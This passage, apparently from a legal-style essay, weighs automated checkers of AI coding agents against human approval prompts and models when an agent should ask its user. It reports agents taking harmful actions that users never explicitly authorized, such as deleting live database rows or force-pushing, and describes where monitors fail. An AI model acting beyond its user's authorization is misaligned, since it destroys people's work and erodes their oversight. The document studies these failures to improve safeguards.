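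OpenAI's figures look better than Anthropic's but are hard to compare with them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the Codex reviewer denied 90.3% of overreaching actions. Those cases were synthetic, whereas Anthropic's were real, and overreach may be easier to spot in invented examples. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that OpenAI's employees had approved themselves, which is a good result only if the employees had been paying attention.

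### How well people check

The alternative to an automated checker is a person who reads each command and clicks to approve it. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

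| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The gap is too large to be chance, but it probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work. The testers had no files of their own at risk and may have wanted to finish. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. The checker's known weakness is misreading consent, which is the main reason it let through 17% of overreaching actions. The study doesn't test this weakness, because the commands were clearly dangerous and the task was mostly to notice danger.

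The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Real users seem to pay more attention to bigger questions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but it is also easier to form an opinion about a plan than about the fiftieth command in a session.

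Anthropic then compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged, all from users who had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session on how much harm was done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of sessions with manual approval, the agent did something at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live database without the user explicitly requesting it, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

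This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Nobody assigned users to one mode or the other, so those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall.

In the manual sessions, Anthropic counted the harmful action as one the user had not explicitly asked for, even though she would normally have clicked to approve it after being shown the exact command. That permission is as specific as it can be, and a court would probably hold her to it. The tester study suggests that Anthropic's grading was still reasonable, because specific words are good evidence of what someone wants only if she has read them. A clear statement rule has the same weakness when legislators vote for a long bill without reading it.

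### When to ask

The formula for the threshold left out the option of asking what the words meant. A judge can't put a question to the Congress of 1973, but an agent can usually put one to its user. Let p be the probability that the user has authorized an action, a the cost of taking it without authorization, and b the cost of leaving it undone when she wanted it. Asking costs c, for the interruption. If she always answers correctly, the expected costs are

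- (1 − p)a for acting
- pb for not acting
- c for asking.

The agent should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. It should ask when p is between c/b and 1 − c/a. If c is more than ab/(a + b), no value of p makes asking worthwhile.

Suppose a user asks the agent to tidy a file, and it is 70% sure that this includes removing the blank lines. She would need a minute to put the lines back if the agent wrongly removed them (a), a minute to remove them herself if it wrongly left them (b), or a minute to read and answer a question (c). On average, removing the lines would take 0.3 minutes of her time, leaving them 0.7, and asking 1, so the agent should remove them without asking. Since c is greater than ab/(a + b), which is half a minute here, the agent shouldn't ask however unsure it is.

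Now suppose she says "clean up the repo", and the agent is 90% sure that she would welcome a force-push. If it force-pushes and is wrong, her colleagues lose ten hours of work, so a is 600 minutes. If it wrongly holds back, she spends ten minutes doing the job herself. Asking her still takes one minute.

| Choice | Removing blank lines | Force-pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.3 minutes | 60 minutes |
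| Don't act | 0.7 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Ask | 1 minute | 1 minute |

Clearly, the agent should ask the user. Being able to ask raises the certainty it needs before force-pushing from 98.4% to 99.8%, because it can remove the doubt by taking a minute of the user's time. An agent that can ask should therefore demand more certainty before a risky action than a judge would with the same stakes. It should also be slower to give up on the action. It should drop the force-push only if the probability is below 10%, whereas without the option of asking it would do so at any probability below 98.4%.

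These figures assume that the user reads the question. Suppose she refuses an unauthorized force-push only 13.6% of the time, like the testers, and always approves one that she wants. Asking would then lose about 53 minutes on average, nearly as much as acting without asking and far more than the 9 minutes lost by not acting. Asking would be the best choice in this example only if she caught at least about 87% of the mistakes.

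Unnecessary questions also make later ones less useful. If the first 50 prompts caused the testers' decline from 17% to 5%, each prompt lowered their chance of catching a dangerous command by about a quarter of a percentage point. If one later mistake would do 600 minutes of harm, each prompt adds around 1.4 minutes of expected harm, more than the minute it takes to answer. The estimate is crude, but it shows why a trivial question can be a safety problem as well as a nuisance. OpenAI warns that too many confirmations could train users to approve everything, and Askell and Carlsmith list needless check-ins on simple tasks among the faults they want Claude to avoid.

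A good checker can limit an agent's interruptions to questions that need the user's attention. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustration based on OpenAI's own use of Codex, in which manual approval would have interrupted a user for 720 of 10,000 actions. The checker denied seven of those 720. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases, so it stopped to ask the user only three times.

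The agent can also make a mistake easier to undo. If it saves a copy of the shared branch before the force-push, restoring a colleague's work might take five minutes instead of ten hours. At 90% confidence, the expected loss from acting falls to half a minute, which is less time than asking would take. OpenAI's suggestion to archive emails instead of deleting them works the same way. A rule that requires express words for every force-push, with or without a backup, will sometimes be stricter than the expected loss justifies, though it is easier to apply than a rule that depends on how good the backup is.

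### How instructions differ from statutes

Several reasons for demanding clarity from Congress apply differently to users' messages. Congress employs professional drafters, and even most of them could not name a clear statement rule. Users type quickly, leave words out and rarely know what the checker requires. A rule that assumes people choose their words with the rule in mind is even less realistic for users than for Congress.

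On the other hand, users can correct a misunderstanding much more easily than Congress can. When the checker blocks something the user wanted, Anthropic advises her to state her intention in her next message and let Claude try again. Manning's clarity tax is then usually just one more sentence. This makes a strict rule easier to justify for an agent than for a court, as long as the user is there to write that sentence. If she has left the agent running overnight, she may lose the night's work.

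A user is also one person, who often has a definite intention, and she wrote all her messages herself. The usual objections to legislative history therefore don't justify ignoring her earlier messages. If she wrote earlier in the session that nobody else uses the branch, a checker should take that into account, even if her latest instruction doesn't repeat it. Anthropic's limit on evidence fits this fairly well, since it keeps all the user's messages and removes the agent's.

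Some instructions do resemble statutes. Users of Claude Code can write standing instructions, such as "never force push", in a file that both the agent and the checker read. Companies can set rules for all their employees. People write these in advance, for situations they can't fully foresee, and the agent may apply them when nobody is available to answer a question. It is reasonable to expect people to word them more carefully than a passing remark.

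Changing standards can also cause problems for standing instructions, as they do for old statutes. Anthropic's original description of auto mode listed pushing directly to a project's main branch among the actions that the checker blocked. The later configuration guide allows it by default. If a team had relied on the old block and never written its own rule, the checker would now allow the push. The problem is milder than the one Justice Brennan described in *Dellmuth*, because the team can print the current rules at any time and add its own.

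Finally, a user may not have the authority she is trying to give. "Cancel my job" doesn't entitle an agent to cancel a colleague's job, and even "cancel job 4821" wouldn't if the colleague owned it. Asking the user to be clearer helps only when the agent is unsure what she wants. If the agent is unsure who owns the job, it has to check, and may have to ask the colleague.
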